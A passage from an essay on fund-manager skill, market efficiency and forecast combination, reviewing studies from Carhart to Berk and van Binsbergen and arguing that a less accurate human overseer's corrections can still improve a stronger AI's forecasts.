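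Suppose a manager has a true alpha of 1.25% a year, or $12.5 million on a $1 billion fund. Luck moves the fund's return up or down each year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Good and bad luck partly cancel over time, so the effect of luck on the average return over T years has a standard deviation, called the standard error, of 5/√T points.

Researchers divide the estimated alpha by its standard error to get a t-statistic. They usually look for a value of at least 2, because a manager with no skill would land outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. The skilled manager's expected t-statistic after T years is

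1.25 ÷ (5/√T) = 0.25 × √T.

This reaches 2 when √T is 8, which takes 64 years. Even then, the manager has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. An 80% chance would require a record of about 129 years.

Using monthly returns doesn't shorten the wait. They provide 12 times as many observations, but each contains a twelfth of the annual alpha and more than a twelfth of the annual noise, so the t-statistic is the same. More separate bets would help, which is one reason an AI overseer's record might be easier to judge.

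Over ten years, the standard error of estimated alpha is 1.6 points, so about one in five managers with this much skill would have a negative estimate. Of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 29 would seem to have beaten the market by more than 3 points a year.

Real records are often noisier than this. Among the funds that Fama and French studied, the average standard error of estimated alpha was 3.4 percentage points a year, and the average fund had just over nine years of returns. With that much noise, a manager needs an estimate of nearly 7% a year to reach a t-statistic of 2.

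### Do winning funds keep winning?

Researchers can learn more from groups of funds, because the luck of individual funds partly averages out. If last year's winners are skilled, they should beat other funds again this year.

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested this on 1,892 American stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Each January he sorted the funds into ten equal groups by their return over the previous year and followed each group for a year. The top group beat the bottom group by 24 percentage points in the year used for sorting and by 8 points in the following year.

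Most of that lead had little to do with picking stocks well. Carhart attributed 4.6 of the 8 points to the kinds of stocks the funds held. The largest part came from momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. A fund that has just had a good year probably owns some of these shares and benefits if it simply keeps them. Carhart thought most of these funds held such shares by accident, since funds that seemed to pursue momentum deliberately did no better after costs. Differences in fees explained another 0.7 points, and trading costs 1 point.

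Nearly all of the remaining 1.7 points came from how badly the bottom group did. The top group beat the second-worst group by 5.4 points, and Carhart could explain all but 0.1 of them. Funds in the bottom group charged an average of 1.92% a year, compared with about 1.1% in most other groups, but they fell behind by about twice their costs. The clearest sign of a lasting difference between managers was therefore among the worst funds.

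The winners' lead also faded quickly. More than 80% of the funds in the top group dropped out of it within a year, close to the 90% expected by chance. After that first year, only the worst funds still did clearly worse than the rest.

Carhart also sorted funds by their alpha over three years, since a single year is a noisy basis for a ranking. Of the funds in the top group, 17% were in it again in the next period, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The top group then earned an alpha of only 0.02% a month after costs, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These funds seem to have been good enough to earn back their costs, unlike most funds.

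Even the one-year pattern may have disappeared. Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, partly because the kinds of stocks past winners favoured no longer did as well. Competition may matter too. According to *What Determines Fund Performance Persistence* (2019), winners are less likely to repeat and losers are more likely to stay at the bottom where funds compete harder.

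Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic found longer-lasting success. They adjusted each fund's alpha for the performance of its benchmark and of similar funds, and the winners they identified this way kept doing well for 36 months. A winner that fails to repeat may still have been skilled, because successful funds attract new money, which can make their skill harder to use.

### Reading the latest scorecard

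S&P's annual *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, tracks the 334 large-company funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. Only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, less than the 6.25% (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) expected if every year's ranking were a coin toss. S&P's analysts present this as evidence that success tends to come from luck.

The result is weaker than it looks. Fifteen funds stayed in the top half, when chance would predict about 21. Even if the funds' results were independent, a shortfall that large would occur about one time in ten. In S&P's other size categories, the share of repeat winners was between 6.6% and 9.8%, above the 6.25% expected by chance.

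The result also depends heavily on the starting year. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there through 2025, about twice the 25% that chance would produce. Of those in the top quarter, 29% stayed there, compared with none in the previous year's scorecard.

These swings most likely happen because styles of investing go in and out of favour. S&P ranks all large-company funds together, whether they buy fast-growing companies or cheap ones. Of the funds that ranked in the bottom quarter over the three years to the end of 2022, 49% ranked in the top quarter over the next three years. Only 6% of the funds in the top quarter stayed there. If luck alone decided the rankings, both figures would be about 25%, or slightly less because of closures. Shares in fast-growing companies fell sharply in 2022 and then recovered, which would have moved many funds from the bottom of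 the ranking to the top.

S&P's longest comparison takes funds that were in the top half over the five years to the end of 2020 and counts how many were in the top half again over the next five. Chance would produce 50% only if every fund were still there to rank. Ganti and colleagues use 50% as the rate for chance and say that stock funds fell well short of it. Of the winning large-company funds, 39.6% finished in the top half again, 34.9% finished in the bottom half, 10.4% closed or merged, and 15.1% changed style.

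Among the funds that remained, the share that won again was therefore

39.6 ÷ (39.6 + 34.9) = 53%.

Of the remaining large-company funds that had been in the bottom half, 42% moved to the top half. Past winners were therefore somewhat more likely to win than past losers. The table shows the same calculation for other categories.

| Share in the top half in 2021–2025, among funds that remained | Winners of 2016–2020 | Losers of 2016–2020 |
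|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 53% | 42% |
| Medium-sized companies | 11% | 83% |
| Small companies | 20% | 82% |
| Companies of mixed sizes | 40% | 67% |
| Intermediate investment-grade bonds | 56% | 45% |
| High-yield bonds | 64% | 36% |

If the rankings depended only on luck, and each fund's luck were independent, the two columns would be about equal. Among funds that hold small and medium-sized companies, past losers did far better than past winners, as we would expect if different investment styles had come into favour. Among high-yield bond funds, past winners did better than past losers. Those winners may have been skilled, but they may also have charged lower fees or taken more risk in both periods.

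### Simulating a world without skill

Researchers can look for skill without following winners from one period to the next by checking whether the whole set of funds contains more extreme records than luck would produce. *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, a set of teaching notes, explains the idea with two imaginary managers, one who always earns 5% and one who always loses 5%. Their returns never vary, so luck can't explain any of the difference between them. When returns swing widely from year to year, luck can explain much more.

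Fama and French used a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial histories by reshuffling real data, to measure how much luck could explain. Their data covered 3,156 funds and the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006.

1. They estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from every monthly return. The fund kept its real ups and downs, but its alpha was now exactly zero.
2. They picked 273 months at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund.
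3. They estimated each fund's alpha again from this artificial history and calculated its t-statistic. Some funds now looked good purely because of which months came up.
4. They ranked the funds by t-statistic and recorded the values at the top, the bottom and in between.
5. They did this 10,000 times and compared the results with the real funds' t-statistics.

The table shows t-statistics for the funds' alphas at several points in the ranking. The alphas adjust for exposure to the market and for tilts towards small companies and cheap stocks.

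| Position in the ranking | Simulated funds with zero alpha | Real funds after expenses | Real funds before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, funds around the 90th percentile had beaten comparable passive portfolios by more than 3.3 points a year. Luck could explain that outperformance, because in about 92% of the simulations, the fund at the 90th percentile had a higher t-statistic than its real counterpart. Real funds matched the simulated ones only from about the 97th percentile up. When Fama and French also adjusted for momentum, real funds did slightly worse than the simulated average even there.

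Measuring alpha after expenses is a demanding test, because a manager needs some skill just to reach zero. Before expenses, the best real funds did better than the best simulated funds, and the worst did worse, which suggests that some managers really did add to returns and others reduced them.

To estimate how much managers differed, Fama and French ran the simulations again and gave each fund a random true alpha. They drew the alphas from a bell curve centred on zero and varied its width until the simulated extremes resembled the real ones. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted best, with a plausible range of 0.75% to 1.75%. For the best managers of funds with more than $1 billion, about 0.75% fitted better.

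On this estimate, the manager who needs 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2 is better than about five-sixths of all managers. Only about one in 40 has a true alpha above 2.5%. The average fund charged about 1.3% a year. If every fund charged that much, about 15% of managers would earn back their fees.

Step 3 is therefore probably false for some managers, but it's hard to tell who they are. Suppose a fund has an estimated alpha of 3% a year before expenses, after ten years with a standard error of 1.6 points. If true alphas have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the best estimate of this fund's true alpha is

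3% × 1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.1%.

With the 3.4-point standard error that was typical of real funds, the best estimate falls to about 0.4%. Neither would cover a 1.3% fee.

A narrow spread doesn't mean managers are incompetent. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, note that luck can become more decisive when elite competitors face each other. If every manager were equally brilliant, luck alone would decide the ranking.

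### Why two similar tests disagreed

An earlier bootstrap study had found much more skill. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, studied 1,788 American stock funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. They calculated that luck alone would give nine of these funds an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 funds achieved it. They concluded that about half of the funds with an alpha above 7% had skilled managers.

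Kosowski, Timmermann, Wermers and White (*Journal of Finance*, 2006) found that the top tenth of funds continued to earn positive alphas, which contradicted Carhart's view of persistence. They found skill mostly among funds that buy fast-growing companies, and the evidence was weaker after 1990.

One reason for the disagreement is that Kosowski and colleagues reshuffled each fund's returns separately, while Fama and French used the same months for every fund. Funds often hold the same stocks, so their luck is related. If 200 funds own many technology shares, and those shares have a lucky decade that the risk adjustments don't capture, all 200 will have high alphas at once. Simulations that give each fund its own random months will almost never produce such a cluster, so the real one will look like skill.

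Fama and French showed how much the choice of method matters by applying their own to the period the original study covered. In that study, funds at the 95th percentile and above beat their simulated counterparts in more than 99% of simulations. When Fama and French used the same months for every fund, the figure for the 95th percentile fell to 82%, and to 68% when they also used their own rules for choosing funds. The original study had required five years of returns, which excludes funds that failed early.

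The results also depended on the period, since the same Fama and French method gave stronger evidence of skill for 1975 to 2002 than for 1984 to 2006. Fama and French suggest that skilled managers may have lost their edge or moved to hedge funds, or that an influx of mediocre managers made the good ones harder to detect. They also warn that the older data are less reliable.

Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to British stock funds. By either method, the average manager failed to beat the market after fees. Before fees, only 5% of managers did better than luck would explain under Kosowski and colleagues' method, and none did under Fama and French's.

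Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns: Reexamining the Evidence*, compared the reliability of the two methods by running simulations in which they knew which funds were skilled. They found that the method of Kosowski and colleagues is too lenient and often detects skill when no fund has any, while Fama and French's method is too strict and can miss funds with large true alphas.

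The strictness comes from funds with short histories. Fama and French included funds with as few as eight months of returns. Harvey and Liu give the example of a fund with 23 months of real returns. Because the simulation picks months at random from the whole period, this fund might get 11 months of returns in one artificial history and 42 in another. With only 11 months, it is much more likely to have a very large t-statistic by chance.

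Fama and French recognised that the number of months would vary, but they expected funds with too many months to offset those with too few. Harvey and Liu show that this doesn't happen, because extra months change the t-statistics much less than missing months do. The simulations therefore contain too many extreme records, and skilled funds look ordinary by comparison.

Harvey and Liu suggest either including only funds with enough data, such as 60 months, or discarding implausible t-statistics from the simulations. With these changes, the evidence of skill after fees falls between the two earlier results. But a 60-month minimum again leaves out funds that failed early.

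### How many managers are skilled?

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) tried to count the skilled managers directly. They estimated that 75.4% of American stock funds had a true alpha of zero after costs, 24% had a negative alpha and only 0.6% had a positive one.

Researchers try to correct for false discoveries, which are unskilled managers who pass a test for skill by luck. *Robust Mutual Fund Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 managers, of whom ten are skilled. If a researcher tests each manager and accepts a 5% risk of passing an unskilled one, about four of the 90 unskilled managers will pass. If all ten skilled managers pass too, nearly a third of the 14 who pass will have done so by luck.

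The example assumes all ten skilled managers pass. If each had a true alpha of 1.25%, yearly noise of 5 percentage points and a ten-year record, only about two would pass. About two-thirds of the managers who passed would then be lucky rather than skilled.

Barras and colleagues estimated the number of zero-alpha funds from p-values. A fund's p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a record at least as extreme as its own. If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Funds with large positive or negative alphas usually have p-values close to 0, so nearly all funds with high p-values should be zero-alpha funds.

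Suppose 380 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. About as many zero-alpha funds should have p-values below 0.5, for a total of about 760. A researcher can then calculate how many of those 760 will seem skilled or unskilled by luck, and subtract those numbers from the counts of funds with unusually good or bad records.

This method works poorly when skill is small compared with noise. About 38% of managers with a true alpha of 1.25% and the same ten-year record would have a p-value above 0.5, compared with 50% of managers with zero alpha. The method would therefore count about three-quarters of these skilled managers as having no alpha.

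Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) raised this objection. In their simulations based on real fund data, the method misclassified 65% of funds with true alphas of 2% or −2% as zero-alpha funds. Barras and colleagues replied that with data up to 2018 and different assumptions, the error rate for a 2% alpha was about a third.

The 0.6% estimate is therefore probably too low. Fama and French's bell curve implies a share closer to 15%, though that figure depends on the shape of the curve and assumes that every fund charges the average fee. The two estimates differ so much partly because a bell curve has many managers with small positive alphas, whom Barras and colleagues' method is most likely to put in the zero group.

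More recent research has concentrated on choosing funds. In *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection*, Zhao, Sun and Feng (2026) limit the influence of months with extreme returns when they estimate alphas. In simulations where such months were common, their method identified more of the skilled funds than older methods. In a test on past returns of American funds, it earned more than the methods they compared it with and had smaller losses along the way.

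## Can managers have skill that never shows up in returns?

Managers can have skill that never shows up in returns, because investors give successful managers more money until it becomes hard to invest it all well. A brilliant manager and a mediocre one may then earn the same return for their investors. Economists who measure the dollars that funds take from the market, or who examine individual trades, find skill that doesn't show up in returns after fees, although they disagree about how much.

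### How extra money uses up an advantage

A manager who finds an underpriced company can buy $1 million of its shares without much effect on the price. An order for $1 billion will push the price up long before the manager has finished buying, so the rest of the money has to go into weaker ideas. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) presents a model of the fund industry based on this limit.

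In a simple version, a is the alpha, before fees, that a manager would earn on the first dollar, and each $1 billion in the fund lowers it by b. If the fund holds q billion dollars and charges a fee f, its investors get

net alpha = a − bq − f.

While this is positive, investors can expect to do better than the index, so they add money and q rises. If it is negative, they take money out. The flow stops when net alpha reaches zero, at

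q = (a − f) ÷ b.

Suppose b is 1 percentage point, two managers both charge 1%, and one is twice as good as the other.

| | Better manager | Weaker manager |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha on the first dollar (a) | 4% | 2% |
| Fund size (q) | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Gross alpha (a − bq) | 1% | 1% |
| Net alpha | 0% | 0% |
| Money taken from the market each year | $30 million | $10 million |

Investors in either fund would do just as well in a costless index fund. The two funds' returns are the same even before fees, because a fund that has reached this size must have a gross alpha equal to its fee. The better manager's skill shows up only in the fund's size and in the $30 million, all of which the manager collects in fees.

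Berk and Green compare a skilled fund manager to a company with a valuable project. The company raises money on ordinary terms, its new investors earn an ordinary return, and whoever owns the idea keeps the gain. The investors' ordinary return doesn't mean the project was worthless.

The better manager could earn more by picking stocks with only $2 billion and putting the rest of the fund into the index. The $2 billion would earn an alpha of 4 − 2 = 2%, or $40 million a year. Investors would let the whole fund grow to $4 billion, where a 1% fee also comes to $40 million. In this version of the model, a successful fund looks more like an index fund as it grows.

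A manager can also protect an advantage by turning money away. Renaissance Technologies closed its Medallion fund to new outside investors in 1993 and has kept it small by paying out profits. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018.

### Why a skilled winner stops winning

Investors don't know a manager's true ability, so they have to estimate it from the fund's returns. Berk and Green assume that luck moves the return on actively managed money by about 20 percentage points a year, while true ability varies by about 6 points between managers. So if a new manager's fund does 12 points better than expected in its first year, investors should raise their estimate of the manager's ability by only about 1 point.

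Suppose a good year raises investors' estimate for the weaker manager from 2% to 3%. They will add money until the fund has grown from $1 billion to $2 billion, when its expected net alpha will be zero again. If the same good year came in the fund's tenth year, they would raise their estimate by only about 0.6 points, because they would already have a long record to judge from.

A fund's past success therefore doesn't predict its future return, even though the manager may be skilled and investors were right to put more money in. This gives a second explanation for the weak persistence that Carhart found. Winners may fail to repeat because they were lucky, or because they were skilled and the new money lowered their returns.

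Berk and Green also estimated how much skill managers would need for the model to fit real funds. They adjusted the spread of ability until the model roughly matched how investors had moved their money and how long funds had survived. In the best fit, the average manager had an alpha of 6.5% on the first dollar, and about 80% of managers could earn more on that dollar than a 1.5% fee.

That estimate depends on investors judging managers' skill correctly. If investors mistake luck for skill and put money into lucky funds, the flows will look much the same, and the model will overestimate managers' skill. A better test would directly measure how much money managers take from the market.

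### Counting dollars instead of percentages

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015) made that measurement in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*. They subtract the return on a comparable passive investment from a fund's gross return, multiply the difference by the fund's size, and call the result the fund's value added. This equals the fees the fund collects plus whatever its investors gain or lose relative to the passive investment.

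For example, a $1 billion fund that charges 1% and trails its benchmark by 0.4 points after fees collects $10 million and leaves its investors $4 million behind the benchmark. The other $6 million comes from beating the benchmark before fees. S&P counts this fund as a failure, but its manager has some skill. If the fund trailed by a full point, its value added would be zero and its fees would come entirely from its investors.

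Peter Lynch's record running Fidelity's Magellan fund shows how far gross alpha and value added can diverge. Berk and van Binsbergen report that in his first five years he had a gross alpha of 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five it was 0.2% a month, on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. His value added still rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

"Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry" covers 5,974 American funds between 1977 and 2011, including funds that closed and funds that own foreign shares. It compares each fund with the mix of Vanguard index funds that most closely followed its returns. Relative to that mix, the average fund added $3.2 million of value a year, in 2000 dollars.

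That average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer. If every fund counts equally, it falls to $140,000 a month. The median fund lost $20,000 a month, and 57% of funds had a negative estimate. Each fund in the top 1% added at least $7.8 million a month. So most funds seem to have lost money to the market, while a few large ones made a lot from it.

Luck can badly distort this measure, because a $10 billion fund that beats its benchmark by one percentage point through luck will seem to have added $100 million. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore checked whether the same funds kept adding value. They divided each fund's average value added to date by a measure of its noise, ranked the funds into ten groups, and followed the groups for three to ten years.

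The top group added more than the bottom group in 54% to 62% of later months, depending on the length of the follow-up period. If nobody had skill, the figure would be about 50%. Over ten years it was 55%, which luck would produce about one time in 18. In a related test, the top group finished in the better half of the ten groups in 58% of months, which luck would produce about one time in 300.

Investors also seemed to know which managers were skilled. The top group managed about a quarter of all the money, and a fund's current fee income predicted its future value added more consistently than its past value added did. We would expect this from Berk and Green's model, in which investors put more money into skilled managers' funds.

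### How much of this survives the objections?

Fama and French call the model "attractive theory" but say their results reject most of its predictions about fund returns. The model predicts a net alpha of zero for every fund, and so for funds as a group, but the funds they studied had a negative net alpha as a group. Their simulations also contradict the prediction that most managers earn back their costs.

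Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the net alpha of the average dollar at about −0.1% a year when they use Vanguard's funds as the benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they use the standard adjustment for size, value and momentum instead, the estimate falls to −0.7%, which is significantly below zero and close to what Fama and French found.

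Berk and van Binsbergen object that investors couldn't have bought the portfolios used for that adjustment. Their returns exclude trading costs, and researchers designed them with hindsight. Vanguard didn't offer an index fund of cheap "value" stocks until 1992. A manager who bought such stocks in 1980 used a strategy that few investors knew about, and finding it early might count as skill.

I think this convincingly defends what the funds did for investors at the time. It is weaker evidence that managers could predict pricing errors, because the extra return on small or cheap companies may be a reward for risk.

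The Vanguard comparison also credits managers for more than picking stocks. It uses index funds' returns after fees, so an active fund that merely copied an index fund would appear to add value equal to Vanguard's fee. When Berk and van Binsbergen remove this credit, average value added falls from $270,000 a month to about $160,000. The top group still adds more than the bottom one in most months, but the difference is no longer statistically significant at five, six, nine or ten years. The evidence that skill lasts for a decade is therefore weaker for stock picking alone.

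Fama and French also object on theoretical grounds. In the model, investors as a group beat the market before costs, which Sharpe's arithmetic rules out for all investors together. The model is consistent with that arithmetic only if someone outside the funds loses. Berk and van Binsbergen suggest that the losers are private investors who trade badly and sensible ones who need to buy or sell, like the index funds in Pedersen's argument.

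Other researchers have questioned whether size hurts returns. In *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021) used the sharp cut-offs in Morningstar's fund ratings. Two funds with almost identical returns can fall on either side of a cut-off, and the one with the better rating then attracts more money. If size hurt returns, that fund should afterwards do worse than the other, but they found little evidence that it did.

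This is a clean test because the extra money has nothing to do with the manager's ability. But it compares funds that differ only modestly in size, so we can't infer from it what happens when a fund grows a hundredfold, as Magellan did. The size of the whole industry may matter more than the size of one fund, because many funds may be competing for the same mispriced shares.

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argues that Berk and Green's model contains a mathematical mistake in how it handles changes in a fund's size, which occur when its investments rise or fall as well as when investors move money. In Farnsworth's alternative, investors judge managers against their peers as well as against a benchmark.

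Some evidence supports the model's central prediction. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated that about three-quarters of funds had a net alpha of zero, which they considered consistent with the model. They also found a significant share of funds with positive net alphas before 1996 but almost none by 2006. Either competition for good managers or a loss of skill could have caused that decline.

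Investors may not have competed away every advantage. DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to choose funds by their characteristics, and the chosen funds earned positive alphas after all costs in later data. If investors moved their money as well as the model assumes, the chosen funds should not have earned positive alphas.

### Somebody has to be paid to inform prices

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a more general argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. But without that research, prices would no longer reflect what it reveals. Fama's later concession about the cost of information rests on this reasoning.

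Suppose it costs a fund $1 million a year to work out what a company is worth, and the funds that do this research can make a total of $10 million a year by trading on it. If five funds do the research, each makes $2 million and keeps $1 million after costs, so other funds join in. If twenty do it, each makes only $500,000, which doesn't cover the research, so some stop. The number settles at ten, where each fund just covers its costs.

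In reality the $10 million would shrink as more funds traded, because their trades would move the price towards the right value, but it wouldn't disappear. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some people trade for reasons unrelated to what a share is worth, so other investors can't tell what the informed funds know directly from the price.

Judging by their returns after costs, none of the ten funds seems to have any skill. But if they all stopped their research, the price would no longer reflect the information they had been adding, and the first fund to resume could make up to $10 million. So managers who fail to beat the market may still be helping to make it hard to beat.

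This argument doesn't justify every fee. It requires only that somebody can earn enough to pay for research, and mutual funds may not do most of that research. An unskilled manager in the same market can charge a fee without adding any information to prices.

Which research is profitable also affects which information prices reflect. Huang and You (2026) point out that a manager who can forecast next quarter's earnings can profit soon after the company announces them, while a manager who trades on a two-year forecast is exposed to many unrelated shocks before profiting from it. They argue that AI could draw managers towards short-term information by making it cheaper to process. Managers might then find the market harder to beat over the next few months and easier to beat over the next few years.

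### The same managers buy well and sell badly

Managers' individual trades are a more direct test of skill, because they don't depend on fees or on how fast a fund grows. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) uses daily records of 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales from 783 professionally managed stock portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The portfolios had an average value of about $573 million.

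They compared each decision with a random one the manager could have made on the same day. For a purchase, the alternative was to buy more of a randomly chosen stock already in the portfolio. For a sale, it was to sell a different, randomly chosen stock from the portfolio. They then compared the stocks' returns over the following year, after adjusting for exposure to common sources of return.

The stocks that managers bought beat the random alternative by nearly 1.2 percentage points. The stocks they sold went on to beat the ones they kept, so their sales did about 0.8 points worse than random sales. These figures are per dollar traded, so a manager who replaced half the portfolio in a year would gain about 0.6 points from buying and lose about 0.4 from selling.

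The likely reason is that managers paid less attention to sales than to purchases. One manager said, "Selling is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea." Managers were over 50% more likely to sell the best and worst recent performers in their portfolios than stocks with middling returns, but past returns had little effect on what they bought.

Managers sold better when something made them look at a stock more closely. On days when a company announced its earnings, their sales of its shares did better than random sales, and more than 1.5 points better than their sales on other days. Their purchases did about equally well on both kinds of day. It seems the managers knew how to sell well but rarely made the effort.

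These managers aren't typical. Many ran concentrated portfolios for pension funds, which had chosen them partly for their past success. On average, the portfolios beat their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year. The result shows that some professionals can pick stocks that will do well, but it is weak evidence of how many can.

Bad selling is also evidence that prices contain predictable errors. If prices already reflected everything these managers knew, their choices could not do predictably better or worse than random ones before trading costs. Anyone who saw their sales could have expected to gain by holding the stocks they sold, unless the risk adjustment missed something.

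### A program that found what managers missed

The Stanford study by Ed deHaan and his colleagues gives some idea of how much public information managers left unused. According to Walsh (2025), *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, the researchers trained an AI program on market data from 1980 to 1990 to learn how 170 public variables related to later stock returns. The program then went through the holdings of about 3,300 funds, one quarter at a time, from 1990 to 2020.

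Each quarter the program sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, it swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar stocks with better prospects. It sold the worst holdings and put the money in an index fund. It then recorded the result and started the next quarter from the manager's real holdings. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the program was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, and the researchers retrained it every year on all the data up to that point.

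The managers had produced an average of $2.8 million of alpha a quarter, and the program's changes added $17.1 million. The program relied mostly on simple facts, such as a company's size and how heavily its shares traded, and its advantage came from combining them in complicated ways.

DeHaan's explanation is that public information can be free to obtain but expensive to use. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since a predictable error can last while finding it costs more than it is worth. In the 1990s a fund would have needed a large team of analysts to do similar work. Leo Breiman didn't publish the standard version of the random forest until 2001, so for the first decade the program used a method that managers didn't have.

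Prices in 1995 may therefore have been close to efficient relative to a manager with the tools of the time, but not relative to a program from the 2020s.

### What happens to step 3

Step 3 of the argument about AI oversight is that prices are efficient relative to fund managers, because managers fail to beat the market. Returns after fees can't establish this. In the example with two managers, both funds have a net alpha of zero, yet both managers can predict pricing errors. Their picks beat the market by 1% before fees, even after investors have given them all the money they can use.

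The evidence on returns before fees is less favourable to managers than the model is. Fama and French found that funds as a group had a gross alpha close to zero, and most of the funds in Berk and van Binsbergen's sample had negative value added. Step 3 may be roughly true of the typical manager, but not of the minority who keep taking money from the market.

The evidence better fits a weaker form of market efficiency, in which most managers can't foresee enough pricing errors to cover the cost of finding them and trading on them. Strict efficiency would mean that they can't foresee any. Step 5, the claim that overseers' corrections don't help, depends on the strict form, unless something like market competition removes the value of an overseer's insight.

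Efficiency can also differ between two decisions the same person makes. The managers in Akepanidtaworn's study added value when they chose what to buy and lost it when they chose what to sell, often on the same day and with the same information. Someone deciding whether to trust the managers' judgement over the market's would need to know whether they were buying or selling.

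## Can a weaker predictor improve a stronger one?

A weaker predictor can improve a stronger one if their errors are different enough. Moving an AI's forecasts slightly towards those of a person whose errors are typically twice as large can still make the AI's forecasts more accurate. The person would need much stronger evidence to justify replacing the AI's forecast altogether.

### Beating, correcting and overriding

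A person beats a predictor if their unaided answers are more accurate than the predictor's. They correct it if they move its answer partway towards their own view, and override it if they replace its answer with their own.

The farmer in the earlier example can't beat the weather model, and overriding it would double the typical error. But the farmer can still improve the model's forecast by subtracting the extra degree it adds.

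The phrase "beat the market" obscures this difference, because fund managers can do it without valuing companies more accurately than the market does. They can look at the price first, and they make money if the shares they consider too cheap tend to do well. The fund record is therefore closer to a test of whether managers can correct prices. Similarly, overseers' corrections could still be useful even if the overseers are less accurate than the AI.

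### How much weight the weaker forecast deserves

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out in 1969 how to combine two forecasts. Their first example, reproduced in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026), used two sets of monthly forecasts of the miles that airline passengers flew in 1953. The forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, but their average had a mean squared error of 150. In July, for example, one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high.

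A simple average works well when the two forecasts are about equally good. Otherwise the better one should get more weight. Suppose neither forecast is biased. Write a for the AI's typical error, h for the human's, and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The best weight on the human, in a formula that Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, take from Bates and Granger, is

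w = (a² − ρah) ÷ (a² + h² − 2ρah).

The combined forecast moves the AI's answer a fraction w of the way towards the human's. The bottom of the formula is positive unless the two forecasts always differ by the same amount, so the human deserves a positive weight whenever

ρ < a ÷ h.

The table gives results for an AI with a typical error of 1 and a human with a typical error of 2. The AI's squared error on its own is 1.

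| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the human | Squared error at the best weight | Squared error of a simple average | Squared error of a full override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.91 | 1.45 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.80 | 2.05 | 4 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight for the human's prediction is 0.6 ÷ 4.2, or about 14%. If the AI predicts 100 and the human predicts 107, the best combined prediction is 101. Using this weight reduces the AI's squared error by about 9%, while overriding the AI every time quadruples it.

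A human can easily correct an AI too much. Giving the human's opinion up to twice the best weight still improves the AI's answer, but giving it more makes the answer worse. At a correlation of 0.2, a human who moves the AI's answer a third of the way towards their own makes it less accurate, even though their opinion contains useful information.

If the human's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the human adds nothing. At 0.8, the best weight on the human's forecast is negative, because the two usually miss in the same direction and the human misses by more. If the human's forecast is above the AI's, the truth is probably below both. Radchenko and colleagues warn that the weights are unstable when the correlation is this high, since a small mistake in estimating it can change them a lot.

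When the AI is much more accurate than the human, combining their predictions helps little, even if their errors are unrelated. If the human's typical error is ten times the AI's, the best weighted average gives the human a weight of about 1% and reduces the squared error by about 1%. If the correlation between their errors is above 0.1, the best weight for the human is no longer positive.

Forecasters' errors are usually correlated because forecasters tend to rely on overlapping information (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between the errors of people and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events and data, but only 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.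 At a correlation of 0.96, a person's forecast should get a positive weight only if their typical error is at most about 4% larger than the model's.

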